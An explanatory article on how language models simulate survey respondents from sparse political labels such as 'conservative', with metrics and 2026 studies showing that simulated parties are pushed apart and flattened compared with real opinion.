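# Stereotyped and exaggerated answers when language models fill in a person's politics from a label or short description

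## What must a model fill in when it is told only "conservative"?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to infer a person's political views from very little information. A researcher who wants to try out a survey cheaply may ask a model to answer it as a conservative man of 45. A chatbot user may mention being a Democrat and then ask for help with a ballot measure. In both cases the model has only a *sparse profile*: a label, a party, a few demographic facts or a short self-description. Each issue the profile leaves out is a *gap* that the model must fill by inferring the person's view. Researchers have found that models tend to fill gaps with answers that follow the party line too closely and vary too little from person to person, and sometimes with leanings of the model's own. Judging these answers requires knowing how much anyone could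 infer about a person's views from the label, which political scientists have studied since the 1960s.

Suppose a model knows only that an American adult calls themselves conservative, and has to answer five questions for this person. The table shows how real conservatives answered them. The abortion figures come from Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24, as reported by Baptist News Global. The rest come from the July 2026 Marquette Law School Poll, whose 1,076 respondents included 388 self-described conservatives. Only about half of those conservatives were asked about the Democratic Socialists. Only abortion is strictly a policy question, but people expect a political label to predict answers to questions like the other four too.

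| Question | More common answer among conservatives | Opposite answer | Haven't heard enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal? | Illegal, 65% | Legal, 34% | not offered |
| Opinion of Israel | Favorable, 57% | Unfavorable, 35% | 8% |
| Opinion of Ukraine | Unfavorable, 46% | Favorable, 44% | 11% |
| Donald Trump's handling of the economy | Approve, 62% | Disapprove, 39% | not offered |
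| Opinion of the Democratic Socialists of America | Unfavorable, 77% | Favorable, 8% | 15% |

A model that always chose the more common answer would get about three of the five right for the average conservative. It would get all five right for at most 46% of conservatives, because only 46% hold the more common view on Ukraine. If the five views were unrelated to each other, that share would drop to about 8%. The real figure depends on the *cross-issue correlation*, meaning how well someone's answer on one issue predicts their answer on another, which can't be worked out from the percentages in the table.

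The label also predicts opinions better on some issues than on others. In the same poll, 8% of conservatives and 56% of liberals liked the Democratic Socialists, but 44% of both conservatives and moderates had a favorable opinion of Ukraine. Adding "very" helps just as unevenly. Among "very" conservative adults, 67% viewed Israel favorably, compared with 51% of the "somewhat" conservative, while 44% and 43% of the two groups viewed Ukraine favorably. In the May 2026 Marquette Law School Poll, 16% of the very conservative and 33% of the somewhat conservative disapproved of Trump's performance as president, and 6% and 14%, respectively, would have voted for a Democrat for Congress.

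### From a label to a probability

The usual way to make a model answer for somebody else is a *persona prompt*, an instruction to respond as a described person would. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives the example of a 45-year-old White man who is a strong Republican. The question follows the description and is worded as it would be in a poll. A model answering this way is called a *simulated respondent*, and many of them form a simulated public.

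*Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) prints the prompts in full and describes how the researchers developed them. At first they asked the model to imagine being a certain person, and it often refused or replied in prose that was hard to process. They reduced the refusals by telling the model to use only the political knowledge that person would have, and the prose replies by requiring a fixed table format. They then combined ages, races, genders, incomes, levels of education and parties into 1,440 invented voters, and asked how warmly each one felt, from 0 to 100, toward 16 groups, including Muslims, immigrants and Republicans. A later version of the prompt came in three forms, one with demographic facts, one with political facts and one with both. The political form gave the person's ideology, party and interest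 in politics, plus the year and the country.

A language model works by assigning probabilities to whatever text might come next. If the prompt numbers the answer options and stops where the answer should go, the probability of each digit can serve as the probability of that answer. Bang and colleagues read answers off in this way from two models whose probabilities are open to inspection, and the option digits carried more than 99% of the total, so the method loses almost nothing. The model computes a score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

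p(option k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting the user chooses. At T = 1, the scores might give two options probabilities of 65% and 35%. At T = 0.5, the same scores give about 78% and 22%, and as T approaches zero, the leading option's probability approaches 100%. So changing the temperature can make a simulated conservative look more or less dogmatic without changing what the model has learned about conservatives.

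Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities. With those models, researchers take one answer per persona, repeat the question and count the answers, or ask the model what percentage of such people would choose each option. These methods can give different results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that described a 70–30 split correctly and then gave the same answer 200 times out of 200.

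The idea of polling a model goes back to Argyle and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (2022), which used GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. The prompts were short first-person backstories that listed a person's demographic traits. Argyle and colleagues argued that the model contained many biases rather than a single one, and that a backstory could select the bias belonging to a particular group. They named this property *algorithmic fidelity*, and the method *silicon sampling*. It has a neat answer to the objection that the text a model learns from overrepresents some kinds of people. Write b for a backstory. Then

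P(answer) = Σ_b P(answer | b) × P(b)

The researcher takes P(b), the mix of people, from a real survey, and the model supplies only P(answer | b), the answers that people of each kind would give. This corrects the mix but not the model's errors about how each kind of person answers, so if the model is wrong about conservatives, simulating the right number of them will reproduce the error. Marketing researchers have since proposed silicon samples for pretests and pilot studies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence on the samples' fidelity.

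### How loosely political views hang together

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that the general public's political beliefs are only weakly *constrained*, meaning that one of a person's opinions only slightly limits what their other opinions are likely to be. A committed ideologue who favors lower taxes will also have predictable views on guns and abortion. But in Converse's account, most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and consistency is found mainly among people who follow politics closely. Kalmoe (2020) reviews the research since then and reaches much the same conclusion, that only a minority hold stable views on policy and only a knowledgeable fraction show signs of real ideology.

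American politics has become far more partisan since 1964, which has made the label more informative, but perhaps by less than it seems. In 2008 Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman found that partisans had sorted without becoming constrained, meaning that their party matched their views better than before but the views themselves remained loosely connected. If party has a correlation of 0.5 with views on taxes and 0.5 with views on abortion, and nothing else connects the two issues, the correlation between those views is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A person's view on one issue is then a poor guide to their view on the other, even though party is a decent guide to each.

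Americans' economic views correlate only weakly with their social or moral views. In *Ideological Labels in America*, Claassen, Tucker and Smith cite correlations of 0.30 from one study and 0.21 and 0.36 from the two samples in another. Squaring these figures shows that the two sets of views share between 4% and 13% of their variation.

There is a serious reply to Converse. Christopher Achen, in 1975, and Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, in 2008, attributed part of the apparent instability of public opinion to measurement error. Survey questions are blunt instruments. People misread them, or hesitate between "agree" and "strongly agree", and this noise makes opinions look less stable and less connected than they are. The standard formula for the effect on a correlation is

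observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

where reliability is the consistency with which a question gets the same answer from the same person. If two opinions have a true correlation of 0.5 and each question has a reliability of 0.6, the survey will show a correlation of 0.3. Bang and colleagues found something that fits this reply in their own data on human respondents: weaker partisans were no less consistent than stronger ones when they answered the same questions twice.

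The dispute affects what a model is guessing when it fills in a gap. If Converse is right, the person sometimes has no opinion and would make up an answer on the spot, whereas if Achen is right, the person has a settled opinion that is hard to guess. On either account, a full set of positions can't be inferred from "conservative" alone. Correcting for noise raises the correlations between single questions, but the economic and social dimensions above each combine several questions, which should already remove much of the noise, and the link between them is still modest.

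People also use the word "conservative" to mean different things. Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Conflicted Conservatism*, found that roughly one in three self-identified conservatives in the United States held liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. They call these people *conflicted conservatives* and find that they nearly always outnumber *constrained* conservatives, who are conservative on both. The Monkey Cage's *The Multiple Meanings of "Conservative"* (2010) describes a third type from their work, *moral* conservatives. Many people seem to take the label from outside politics, because they are religious or traditional in their own lives, and apply it to their politics too. Truthout's *America Not as Politically Conservative as You Think* covered an earlier working paper by the same two political scientists, which gave similar proportions, with about a quarter of self-described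 conservatives conservative across the issues and 30% conservative on none.

Ellis and Stimson argue that people who call themselves conservative while holding liberal views are not simply ignorant of what the words mean. Ignorance would produce mistakes in both directions, and they found almost nobody who claimed to be liberal while holding conservative views. This part of their case is less secure than the rest, because other studies did find such people. Claassen and colleagues asked people for their positions on 14 issues and how they would label each position. They found conflicted conservatism among more than 30% of Americans, most often on education and welfare spending, but also conflicted liberalism among 20%. They cite a study by Popp and Rudolph that used other measures and counted slightly more conflicted liberals (13%) than conflicted conservatives (10%), so the size of each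 group clearly depends on how one measures it.

All of these figures also predate Trump's presidencies, and some conflicted conservatives may since have changed their label or their views. Recent surveys still do not show a uniform bloc. Pew Research Center's (2026) typology of the public includes two groups of firmly pro-Trump conservative Republicans, which together make up 21% of adults. In Pew Research Center's *Religion, partisanship and ideology*, 33% of adults called themselves conservative or very conservative. The comparison is rough because the surveys are a couple of years apart, but even if everyone in those two groups uses the label, about a third of self-described conservatives must fall outside them. Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology and their party's*, a survey of 5,103 adults in April 2026, also found that only about a quarter of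 partisans placed themselves at the same point as their party on an 11-point scale. However, exact matches on so fine a scale would be uncommon in any case, and the average ratings for self and party were similar.

### What a correct filling-in would be

A model should fill a gap by reproducing the distribution of views among people who share the profile. For the conservative in the table, that means putting about 65% on abortion being "illegal" and 34% on "legal". Putting 99% on "illegal" would be overconfident, but putting 50% on each to avoid stereotyping would also be an error, because it ignores information in the profile.

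Simulated answers can match the real percentages on every question and still misrepresent people's views. Suppose 34 of 100 simulated conservatives favor legal abortion and say so whenever they are asked. In another version, each of the 100 has a 34% chance of saying "legal" each time. Both versions produce the same *topline*, the overall percentage giving each answer, but everyone in the second answers at random and nobody actually supports legal abortion. Someone using it to study changes of opinion would see many people switch answers from one week to the next when no opinions had changed. The simulation must also combine views as real people do. If the 34 who favor legal abortion are always the same ones who disapprove of Trump's economic record and dislike Israel, the simulated public splits into two camps, while the real public holds many mixtures of these views.

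Even a perfect simulator would not match a survey exactly, since any two samples of real people differ by chance. Bang and colleagues estimate this unavoidable error, the *human floor*, by measuring the difference between two halves of a human sample.

The phrase "people who share the profile" refers to a population, but the label "conservative" doesn't specify which one. A conservative in Britain is unlikely to share an American conservative's views on health care, and American conservatives in 2010 had different views on Russia and trade from those in 2026. Bisbee and colleagues included the year and country in their prompts, which removes part of the ambiguity. The problem is harder for a chatbot, because people who mention in conversation that they are conservative may differ from people who tick "conservative" on a survey form, and no poll has sampled the first group.

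### Simulating a public, predicting a person, advising a person

How much of this standard matters depends on what the answers are for.

A pollster who simulates a public needs the right percentages, the right amount of disagreement among people with the same label, realistic combinations of views, and simulated individuals whose views stay consistent. No simulated respondent has to match a specific real person.

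Predicting one person's view is a different task. The best single guess about our conservative is that they want abortion to be illegal, which will be right about 65% of the time. No model can guess more accurately from the label alone, but it can give a probability that reflects this uncertainty. The *Brier score* measures the squared difference between the stated probability and what turns out to be true (lower is better). With the split rounded to 65–35, a model that gives a probability of 65% scores 0.23 on average, and one that gives 100% scores 0.35. Both make the same guess and have the same accuracy, so a study that reports only accuracy will miss the difference. Best guesses about individuals also don't add up to a realistic population. If a model makes the best guess for each of a thousand conservatives, all thousand will oppose legal abortion. The result is a *caricature*, a portrayal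 that exaggerates a trait that really does distinguish the group, even though each guess was the best one available.

A wrong guess matters more when the model gives advice. Suppose the same person asks a chatbot how to vote on a measure that protects access to abortion. If the model acts on its best guess, it steers about a third of such users against their own views. More information about conservatives in general would not help, because the missing fact is about this person. But an adviser, unlike a pollster running a simulation, can ask. As a rule of thumb, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the bother of one more question. With a 35% chance of error on a voting decision, the model should clearly ask. The case for asking is even stronger when the model acts for someone, by filling in a form or sending a letter to a member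 of Congress, since the person may never get to see and correct the guess.

Wrong guesses of this kind would also affect some conservatives more than others. A constrained conservative would rarely notice that the model was guessing, while a conflicted one would get bad advice on abortion, welfare spending and schools.

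## How can exaggeration be told apart from a real difference between groups?

Liberals and conservatives disagree about a great deal, so a model's different answers for the two groups do not by themselves show stereotyping. For example, far more liberals than conservatives like the Democratic Socialists, so a model that gave the same answer about them when it answers as either group would be wrong. To judge whether the difference is too large, researchers have compared the model's answers with what the same model writes without a persona and with what real people answer in surveys.

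### Caricature in free text

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, compared a model's outputs with each other. Following Perkins (1975), they held that a caricature must *individuate* its subject, or set it apart from others, and *exaggerate* the features that do so. Drawing a politician's large nose even larger meets both conditions, while drawing him with somebody else's face only produces a bad likeness. A simulated conservative who writes differently from an average person meets only the first condition. Cheng and colleagues accept that this is often legitimate, since opinions on many topics do differ between groups.

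The method needs three sets of 100 texts from the model (GPT-4 in the experiments). In the first, a conservative comments on a topic such as health in an online forum. In the second, "a person" comments on the same topic. In the third, a conservative comments on no particular topic.

To measure individuation, they converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to tell the conservative's comments on health from the person's. The score is the classifier's accuracy on texts not used in training. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and means the persona has made no detectable difference, so the method stops there.

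Measuring exaggeration takes a scale that runs from talking about health to talking like a conservative. Cheng and colleagues found the words that were significantly more common in the conservative's topic-free texts than in the person's comments on health, and the words for which the reverse was true. They averaged the embeddings for each list and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction, or axis. The cosine similarity of a text to this axis (written "cos" below) shows how far it leans toward the conservative end, and they rescaled the result:

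exaggeration = [cos(conservative on health) − cos(person on health)] / [cos(conservative, no topic) − cos(person on health)]

A score of 0 means the comments read like anyone's comments on health, and 1 means they contain as much conservatism as texts written without a topic. "Conservative" was among the five highest-scoring personas in both forum posts and interview answers. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones.

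This calculation uses no human writing, so by itself it can't show whether a difference is exaggerated. If real conservatives bring up taxes and big government whenever they discuss health, an accurate simulation of them would get a high score. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either, since GPT-4's simulated women scored low even though the model had them writing about vacuum cleaners and housework.

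### A worked example with survey answers

Surveys provide real people's answers to compare with the model's. Suppose there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and 70% of real liberals and 40% of real conservatives support a proposal, while 98% of the model's simulated liberals and 5% of its simulated conservatives do.

| Measure | Real people | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline "yes" | 55% | 51.5% | 3.5 points too low |
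| Party gap | 30 points | 93 points | 3.1 times too large |
| Within-group spread (standard deviation) | 0.47 | 0.18 | about 0.4 of the real value |
| Eta-squared | 0.091 | 0.866 | +0.775 |
| Cramér's V | 0.30 | 0.93 | +0.63 |

The *party-gap ratio* is the gap between groups in the model's answers divided by the gap in people's answers. The groups here are ideological, but the calculation is the same for parties. For a yes/no question, the standard deviation within a group is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share saying yes, so it is largest at 50% and zero when everyone gives the same answer. The table uses the square root of the average of the two groups' squared standard deviations.

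*Eta-squared* is the share of all variation in the answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

With two equal groups and a yes/no question, the variation between groups is the square of half the gap, and the total variation is p × (1 − p), where p is the overall share answering yes. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.15² / (0.55 × 0.45) = 0.09 for the real people and 0.465² / (0.515 × 0.485) = 0.87 for the model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the real people's figure from the model's and calls the result the *stereotyping index*. A positive index means that the label predicts a simulated person's answer better than it predicts a real person's.

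Eta-squared treats answers as numbers, which makes no sense for a set of options such as "most people can be trusted", "you can't be too careful" and "it depends". For these Chen and colleagues use *Cramér's V*:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here χ² measures how far the counts in a table of groups by answers depart from those expected if group and answer were unrelated. The number of respondents is n, and m is one less than the number of groups or the number of answers, whichever is smaller. V also runs from 0 to 1, but it is not comparable with eta-squared. With two groups and two answers, V is the square root of eta-squared, which is why the same distortion comes to 0.63 on one measure and 0.775 on the other.

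The topline in the example is nearly right because the model's errors cancel. The model puts liberals 28 points too high and conservatives 35 points too low, for an average error of 3.5 points. A pollster who checked only the overall percentage would probably think the model was accurate. The survey firm Verasight has seen something similar in practice. Morris and Leff (2026) recall in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the firm's simulated samples came within four points on frequently asked political questions, but that these toplines resulted from many subgroup errors.

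The stereotyping index ignores direction. If a model had the two groups backwards, with 40% of liberals and 70% of conservatives saying yes, the index would still be zero. The index also varies by chance, so Chen and colleagues recompute it on 500 random resamples of the respondents to get a margin of error. The share of variation explained by party differed by up to 20% between two halves of the human samples that Bang and colleagues used, so a small excess in a model is weak evidence of exaggeration.

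Ratios have a different problem. They become huge when the real gap is close to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore separately count *spurious splits*, cases where real groups differ by 10 points or less but simulated groups differ by 25 or more. Many of these would hardly count as caricatures under Cheng and colleagues' definition, because there is little or no real difference to exaggerate.

The index also depends on how researchers collect the answers. As noted earlier, a model can describe a split correctly and still give the same answer every time it plays one person. In the example, all its simulated liberals would then say yes and all its simulated conservatives no, so eta-squared would be 1 even if the model could state the real percentages exactly. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that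 simulate one respondent at a time. Asking directly for a group's percentages worked better, especially for the spread. A high index therefore shows that the simulated public is distorted, but not that the model's estimate of conservatives' views is wrong.

### Flattening and exaggeration can both be true

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found that models *flatten* groups, meaning that they show too little variety within each group. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate the importance of group membership. They present this as the opposite of flattening, but they use the word to mean washing out the differences between groups, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

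Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, Millennials and people with impaired vision, and compared their free-text answers with those of four models from 2023. For each identity they took 100 answers and measured variety in four ways:

- how many of an answer's words and word pairs were rare in the other 99
- the average distance between the embeddings of two answers
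- the total variance of the embeddings
- how many options on a five-point scale the answers covered, once people had rated their own answers and a model had rated the simulated ones

None of the 16 identities was political, though some of the questions were, so the study bears on party labels only by analogy.

In the worked example, the gap between the groups triples while the spread within them falls by more than half. On a yes/no question, it is almost unavoidable that these changes happen together, because the spread within a group depends only on the percentage, and moving a group from 70% to 98% shrinks it.

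On longer scales, the stereotyping index can be high even when the party gap is accurate. Suppose real liberals average 3 and real conservatives 5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Eta-squared is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. A model that gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in each group has an eta-squared of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. Its stereotyping index is 0.60, even though its party gap matches the real one. The index doesn't show whether a model pushes groups apart or makes their members too alike, so the gap and the spread should be reported with it.

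*Answering the persona, not the person* shows the same ambiguity in real data. The variance explained by the persona, as a share of the variance in human answers, was 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.19 among people. As a share of each model's own variance, it was 0.70 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini looks better than Gemini on the first measure but worse on the second because its answers varied less overall.

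Flattening in Chen and colleagues' sense also occurs. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulation pulled every party toward an even split. Its errors were 10 to 14 points within parties, compared with 6.6 points overall. A large error within parties is therefore not evidence of exaggeration unless its direction is known.

Wang and colleagues treat *misportrayal* as a separate fault. They asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to, and found that for some identities the models' answers were more like these outsiders' answers than like those of actual members. The measures in the table would not detect this, because a simulation could correctly have 40% of conservatives saying yes but give them the reasons that liberals imagine conservatives have.

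### Measures that need several questions

*Cross-issue correlation* shows whether a simulated public combines views as real people do. Bang and colleagues take all pairs of questions from different domains, such as climate policy and veterans' care, average the absolute correlations between the answers, and divide by the same average for real people.

Exaggerating a label's effect also inflates this measure. Suppose a second question divides liberals and conservatives as much as the first does, and only the label connects the two. As with taxes and abortion earlier, the correlation between the answers is then the product of each question's correlation with the label. That is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 among people and 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87 in the model, so a simulated person's answer to one question would strongly predict their answer to the other.

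*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions, using two measures that each summarize many correlations at once. The first is the share of variation captured by the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation. If every pair of ten questions correlates at 0.09, that share is 18%, and if every pair correlates at 0.87, it is 88%. The second measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when all the questions are unrelated and 0 when some answer is perfectly predictable from the rest.

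A model can score well on correlations for a bad reason, however, since people who answer at random show no correlations at all. The check on this is *test-retest reliability*, which Bang and colleagues compute as

reliability = variance of expected answers between persons / (that variance + average variance of one person's repeated answers)

They then divide by the correlation between real people's answers to the same questions on two occasions. Some people will have changed their minds in between, so this correlation is a lower bound on how consistently people answer.

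Judged only by this measure of stability, the caricature in the worked example looks far more like real people than a simulator with the correct percentages does. That simulator knows only the label and draws a fresh answer each time, with probabilities of 70% and 40%. The label is the only lasting difference between its simulated people, so its reliability equals its eta-squared, 0.09. If they were asked the same question twice, 45% would change their answer. In the caricatured version only 7% would, and in one of Bang and colleagues' surveys, real respondents switched sides over ten days in 8% of cases.

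Given only a label, a model that draws its answers this way can match the percentages or the stability of real opinion, but not both. Bang and colleagues tested a sampler of this kind that used no language model and drew every answer from the real percentages for the person's party. On the same survey, its reliability was 13% of the human level. Its cross-issue correlation was about half the human level, presumably because real people's views are also linked by things other than party. They compare methods at the same level of reliability so that noise isn't mistaken for realism.

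Political scientists often reduce many answers to an *ideal point*, a single left-right score for each person. A common model is

P(person i says yes to question j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_j × θ_i − a_j)))

where θ_i is the person's ideal point, b_j is how sharply the question separates left from right, and a_j is how hard it is to say yes to. Software looks for the values that best fit everyone's answers. The usual subjects are politicians, and the scores can mislead even there: *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) shows that protest votes can make members of the U.S. House look less extreme than they are.

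An inflated gap between ideal points means simulated liberals and conservatives are further apart across the whole set of questions than real ones. If b is 1 and everyone in a group has the same score, the percentages in the worked example put the real groups 1.25 units apart and the simulated groups 6.8. The gap is 5.5 times too large in these units but 3.1 times in percentage points, because percentages change less per unit near 0 and 100. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every θ and halving every b would leave the probabilities unchanged, so real and simulated people must be scored with the same values for the questions.

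*Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) shows that, among candidates for office, the vast majority of Democrats fall to the left of the vast majority of Republicans. A simulated public with an exaggerated gap between the parties looks more like those candidates than like voters, and it includes few of the conflicted conservatives described earlier.

A simulation could get the gap between groups right and still leave out some kinds of voters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a voter can be moderate by holding moderate opinions, by holding none, or by holding strong opinions that offset each other. All three can produce a score near the middle, so a simulation could fill the center with people who hold moderate opinions and leave out everyone who is far left on one issue and far right on another.

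### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Many studies report how often a model guesses a real person's answer. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, explain why this figure can mislead: if 90% of people agree on an issue, a model that always gives the majority answer is 90% accurate and has learned nothing about who disagrees. They prefer the *proportionate reduction in error*:

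PRE = (errors from always giving the majority answer − the model's errors) / errors from always giving the majority answer

This score is 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the majority answer, and 1 for a perfect model. It accounts for questions that most people answer the same way, but it does not detect caricature. The next table uses the worked example again, with each simulated person matched to a random real person who has the same label.

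| Method of answering | Accuracy | PRE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 55% | 0 |
| Exact simulation (70% and 40% say yes) | 55% | 0 |
| Caricature (98% and 5% say yes) | 64% | 0.20 |
| Lookup table ("yes" for every liberal, "no" for every conservative) | 65% | 0.22 |

The caricature scores nine points higher than the exact simulation because accuracy is highest when everyone is given their group's more common answer. The lookup table in the bottom row shows that the label alone accounts for all of the 64% accuracy, which might otherwise be mistaken for insight into individuals.

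Chen and colleagues find that much earlier work lacks a *non-LLM baseline* of this kind. They built four, fitting them to half of the real respondents and testing them on the other half. The simplest always gives the most common answer to the question. A lookup table gives the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, or among a broader group when fewer than 20 people match. The other two are standard statistical predictors, a logistic regression and a random forest.

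Baselines also help interpret low accuracy, which may only mean that a question is hard. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that language models correctly guessed 23% of people's positions on Taiwan's independence or unification with China. A random forest correctly guessed 56%, so people's positions were much more predictable than the language models' accuracy suggests.

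For whole simulated publics, as opposed to individual guesses, the tougher comparison is a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical model that generates artificial respondents. Their answers have the right percentages on each question and the right correlations between questions, but the model uses no information about what the questions mean. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a language model that can't beat the copula on distributions, correlations and reliability does no better than the pattern of human correlations alone.

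A fair objection to all of these baselines is that they learn from real answers to the test questions, while people turn to simulation largely because they don't have such answers. A language model that only matched the lookup table on a question nobody had polled would be quite useful. The baseline is still the right measure of how much a profile reveals about a person, but a model that loses to it can be useful where no survey exists.

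## How much do models exaggerate, and for whom?

In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer survey questions as real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras report in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) that the answers looked right on average but varied much less than real people's, and that the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were different. That study covered only ChatGPT, but four studies from 2026 cover dozens of models between them, and all four find serious distortions. The severity depends on the question, the model and the measure, and some of the largest figures need qualifying.

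### How much of an answer the label determines

Chen and colleagues report the most extreme figures. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models profiles of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, between 2016 and 2024. Each profile listed a person's age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views. The models then answered ten of the survey's questions, each for about 100 people.

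Real people and models were both asked whether it is better for everyone if the man goes out to work and the woman looks after the home. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers and 60–69% in the models' answers. The contrast is even greater for confidence in banks, where political views explain 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to 67% in the models. Across seven political categories, the share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24%. Someone who relied on the simulation would greatly overestimate how much trust in banks differs between left and right.

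These are the extreme cases. The median stereotyping index on this survey was only about +0.03 to +0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. That median combines politics with sex, race, education and region, so the effects for politics alone may be larger. It also covers only the three questions whose answers form a scale (happiness, gender roles and banks) and excludes those on abortion, guns, marijuana and the death penalty.

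An index this small could also arise largely by chance. When n people fall into k groups that have nothing to do with their answers, eta-squared still averages

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

With seven political categories and 100 simulated people, the inflation is 0.06. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figure from thousands of respondents, where the inflation is almost zero, so subtracting the human figure doesn't cancel it out. Resampling the same 100 people doesn't remove it either. Chance can't produce a figure of 67%, so the exaggeration on gender roles and banks is real, but the study can't show precisely how large the typical exaggeration is.

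Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing real and simulated samples of the same size. They used three American surveys. The first had 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, the second had 12 about subjects such as redistribution, guns and abortion, and the third covered five areas of federal spending. Each simulated respondent had the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real one. The table shows the results as multiples of the human figure, so a perfect simulation would score about 1 in every row. The second column is the human floor described earlier.

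| Measure | Two human samples | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 0.98–1.08 | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 0.98–1.09 | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 1.01–1.20 | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread within parties | 1.00–1.04 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |

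Qwen (Alibaba) and Gemma (Google) are open models whose ranges cover all three surveys, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol answered only the first. All three models err in the same direction on every measure, but in different proportions. Qwen mainly pushes the parties apart and keeps most of the variety within each one, whereas Gemma also removes more than a third of that variety. In Converse's terms, the simulated public is made up of committed ideologues, who are a minority of real citizens.

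Because no share can exceed 100%, the figure of 7.56 also means that party can explain at most about 13% of the variation in the real respondents' answers. Even on questions about taxes and climate policy, most of the differences between Americans' answers have little to do with party.

GPT-6.1-Sol is the newest commercial model in the four studies, so its result is the most relevant to current systems. But part of that result may come from the procedure. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a person's questions in one go and could make each answer consistent with the previous ones, while Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately. Answering in one go could easily raise the correlation between issues, but it is a less obvious explanation for the wide gap between the parties.

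Simulated people can also react too strongly to what they read. Bang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people read a news-style text about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before giving their views on federal spending. Among real people, a text moved opinion on its own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 among Qwen's simulated respondents and 0.45 among Gemma's. Qwen's simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, so a campaign could use Qwen to learn which message works best but would badly overestimate the size of its effect.

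### How far apart models place the parties

Shor and colleagues tested about 30 models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which more than 17,000 Americans answered. Their paper is a draft with several empty sections, so the evidence is mostly in its tables. For 27 of the models, they used the answers to place real and simulated respondents on a common left-right scale. By the draft's figures, 26 of these models put Democrats and Republicans 22% to 324% further apart than they really are. The exception, a small IBM model, put them 25% closer together.

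As in the earlier worked example, these percentages look worse than the equivalent gaps in survey answers would. The draft's reliable findings are the direction and how widely it holds across developers, since the 26 models include ones from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

Larger models did not do better. The median excess was 120% among small models, 262% among commercial cloud models, and 264% among large models that users can run themselves. The other studies found similar results. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities on the American survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median index of +0.10, compared with +0.06 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Bang and colleagues' study, the most capable model was the most extreme. None of these comparisons isolates size, because the models also differ in their training, but there is no sign that the problem lessens as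 models improve.

More capable models can give answers that are both more accurate and more exaggerated. The cloud models in the draft matched individual answers 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the small models. A benchmark based on individual answers can give a model a higher score for exaggerating, as in the earlier lookup-table example.

### What the exaggeration does to predictions and decisions

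If a model knows only a few labels, exaggerating their effect can't make it more accurate than a lookup table that uses the same labels. On the American survey, none of the language models beat Chen and colleagues' lookup table, which uses education, race, sex and political views and was right 58.9% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 tied with it when asked for probabilities, while the smaller Llama model was right about 50% of the time. Logistic regression reached 62.2%.

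The lookup table did even better relative to the models on the World Values Survey, where the profiles gave a person's country but no political label. The models were right 17–28% of the time and the table about 39%. These results are weak evidence about political stereotypes, but they suggest that models have more trouble with countries than with American party labels.

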